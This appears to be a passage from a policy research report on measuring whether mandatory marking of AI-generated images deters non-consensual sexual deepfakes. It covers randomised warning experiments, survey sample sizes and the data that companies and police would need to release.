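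*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest existing study of AI misuse, though it concerns a criminal law and a website closure. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent, in April 2025. The website MrDeepfakes closed a week later. The study compared the deepfake section of each of three other sites with a weighted average of the same site's sections for other kinds of pornography, which had closely tracked the deepfake section before these events. The gap that opened afterwards was the estimate of their effect.

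Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that the deepfake section of one site, which they call Website A, gained 737 more posts a week than predicted. A board for sexual requests on the anonymous forum 4chan gained 3,294 more than predicted. In a sample of that board's threads, 86% began with a request for a sexual fake. They conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

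The cause of these increases is less clear than the increases themselves. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so comparing against them couldn't rule out general growth in AI use as the cause. This may matter, because on Website B posts tagged "AI-generated" rose significantly while posts tagged "Fakes", meaning images altered to look like someone else, did not. Website A's rise also began before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. A study of a marking law could partly control for general growth in AI use by comparing harmful AI images with harmless ones from the same tools.

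### Randomised notices about traceability

A provider could find out whether telling people about tracing changes what they do. When somebody uploads a photograph of a real person for editing, the service would show one of four screens, chosen at random for each account:

- the usual editing page
- a neutral page that takes one extra click
- a page saying that making sexual images of people without their consent is a crime, where it is one
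- the same legal warning, plus a statement that the service records the request with the user's account details.

The difference between the last two groups measures the effect of mentioning traceability. The neutral page shows how much of any effect comes from the interruption itself, which the Australian trials couldn't determine. The service should refuse abusive requests in every group and count the attempts, so that the experiment doesn't harm anyone.

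Prichard and colleagues needed only 528 people for their 2022 trial because 60% of those who saw no warning went ahead. Abusive requests to an ordinary image editor are much rarer, so only a large service could run a similar trial. If one uploader in 1,000 makes such a request, detecting a 30% fall takes about 150,000 people in each group, and detecting a 10% fall takes about 1.5 million.

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but several things could still bias the result. Users who see different screens may talk to each other, which would shrink the difference between groups. Some may reword a request so that the filter no longer flags it as abusive. Others may leave for a nudification site, and the provider would record their departure as a success. The experiment should run for more than six months, because the fall in Swedish traffic lasted about that long. Even then, it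 would measure the effect of a notice and not of the mandate itself.

### Repeated anonymous surveys

Surveys can cover misuse on every tool, including those that keep no records. Each year, researchers would ask a new random sample of people whether they had made or shared a sexual deepfake without consent, which tool they used, and how likely they thought it was that someone would trace it to them.

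An evaluation needs to ask what people have done in the past 12 months. Hedrih reports that the survey behind the 3.2% figure asked what people had done since they turned 18. Somebody who made a deepfake in 2024 would have to answer yes for the rest of their life, so the figure would barely move even if a law stopped all new offences. Questions about acquaintances can also count the same offender many times. Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, reports that nearly one in five American teenagers had made sexual AI imagery or knew someone who had. One boy whose whole class knows what he did could produce 30 positive answers.

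A mandate may also make people less willing to admit to making deepfakes, if they come to see them as traceable and shameful. Admissions could then fall while behaviour stays the same. Researchers can check for this by asking separate samples whether anyone has made a deepfake of them, although many victims never find out.

### How large the surveys must be

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If $p_1$ is the share who offend before the mandate and $p_2$ the share afterwards, the number of people needed in each wave is approximately

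$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a 10% fall from 3.2%, $p_2$ is 2.88%, and

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0310 + 0.0280)}{0.0032^2} \approx 45{,}000$$

The next table uses the same starting point for decreases of other sizes. Two of them are the previous section's central estimate and the version of that estimate for marks that identify only the service. These two only indicate the scale, because they are estimates of the number of fakes, while surveys count people.

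| Fall to detect | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6,700 |
| 10% | 45,000 |
| 6.7% (central estimate) | 102,000 |
| 1.3% (mark identifies only the service) | 2.8 million |

A survey wave of 7,200 people, about the size of the existing survey, could detect only a fall of about a quarter or more. The 2,400 people in any one of its three countries could reveal only a fall of about 40% or more. A survey that size could easily find no significant change even if the mandate had the effect assumed in the central estimate. No realistic survey could detect the effect expected from today's service-level marks.

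In practice, the survey would need to be even larger. The share of people who offended in the past year will be smaller than the share who have ever offended, and if it were 1%, detecting a 10% fall would take 148,000 people per wave. Comparing two countries also takes a larger sample, because the change in the second country is uncertain too. If both started at 3.2%, the comparison would take about 93,000 people per country per wave, or roughly 370,000 interviews in total. Careless answers also make a fall harder to detect. If one percentage point of the 3.2% came from people who ticked the wrong box, a 10% fall in actual offending would lower the measured figure by only 7%, and the survey would need about 97,000 people per wave.

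Researchers can survey fewer people if they choose groups in which misuse is common. If 10% of students at certain schools had made a fake in the past year, detecting a 10% fall (from 10% to 9%) would take about 13,500 students per wave. The survey would need somewhat more than that because students at the same school resemble each other.

Perceived risk is much cheaper to measure because everyone can give an answer. If people's estimates of the chance of being traced have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a survey of about 3,500 people per wave can detect a change of two points. It would make sense to measure perceived risk first, because the larger survey may not be worth paying for if beliefs haven't changed.

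### Signs of deterrence, displacement and removal

No single measure can show whether people stopped making fakes, moved to another tool, or had their fakes deleted by a platform, but several measures together might.

| Measure | If people stop | If people move | If platforms only remove more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests to covered tools | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Use of nudification sites and other unmarked tools | No rise | Rises | No change |
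| Number of new fakes without a mark | No rise | Rises | No change |
| All fakes uploaded, including those later deleted | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Time a fake stays online | No change | No change | Falls |
| People who admit making a fake in the past year | Fall | Little change | Little change |

The third row concerns the number of unmarked fakes, not their share of all fakes. If users of covered tools stopped making fakes, there would be fewer marked fakes, so the unmarked share would rise even though nobody had switched to uncovered tools.

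Abusive requests could also fall because the service closed accounts, which stops people without deterring them. Researchers could check for this by looking separately at users the service has never warned or suspended. If fear of being traced is the cause, abusive requests should fall most among people whose perceived risk of being traced rose most.

### Data that companies and police would have to release

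Outsiders can't fill in most of that table today. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no filter for labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues could get a meaningful breakdown of decisions about synthetic media only for Instagram, where 99.97% of those decisions were removals or demotions. The platforms' research interfaces leave out AI labels. Platforms also strip most provenance metadata from uploads, so a researcher who downloads a fake often can't tell whether it was uploaded with a signed record.

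An evaluation would need the following, as monthly totals without names:

- **AI providers:** active users and abusive requests by country, including refused requests; accounts closed; and the dates on which marks, notices and filters changed.
- **Platforms:** abusive fakes uploaded, including deleted ones; whether each had a mark on arrival; how the platform found it; and how long it stayed up.
- **Police and prosecutors:** the date of each offence, the tool used, how they identified the suspect, and the outcome.

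Providers and platforms would also need to keep a random sample of cases and recheck it with the same version of their detector each year. Otherwise, improvements in detection would look like an increase in misuse.

NCMEC could help by replacing its single checkbox with separate categories for AI-made images, attempts to make them, and old images found in training data. It told Pfefferkorn that it is working on more detailed reporting, but that companies decide what to enter. According to its 2025 figures, more than 10% of industry reports didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence took place.
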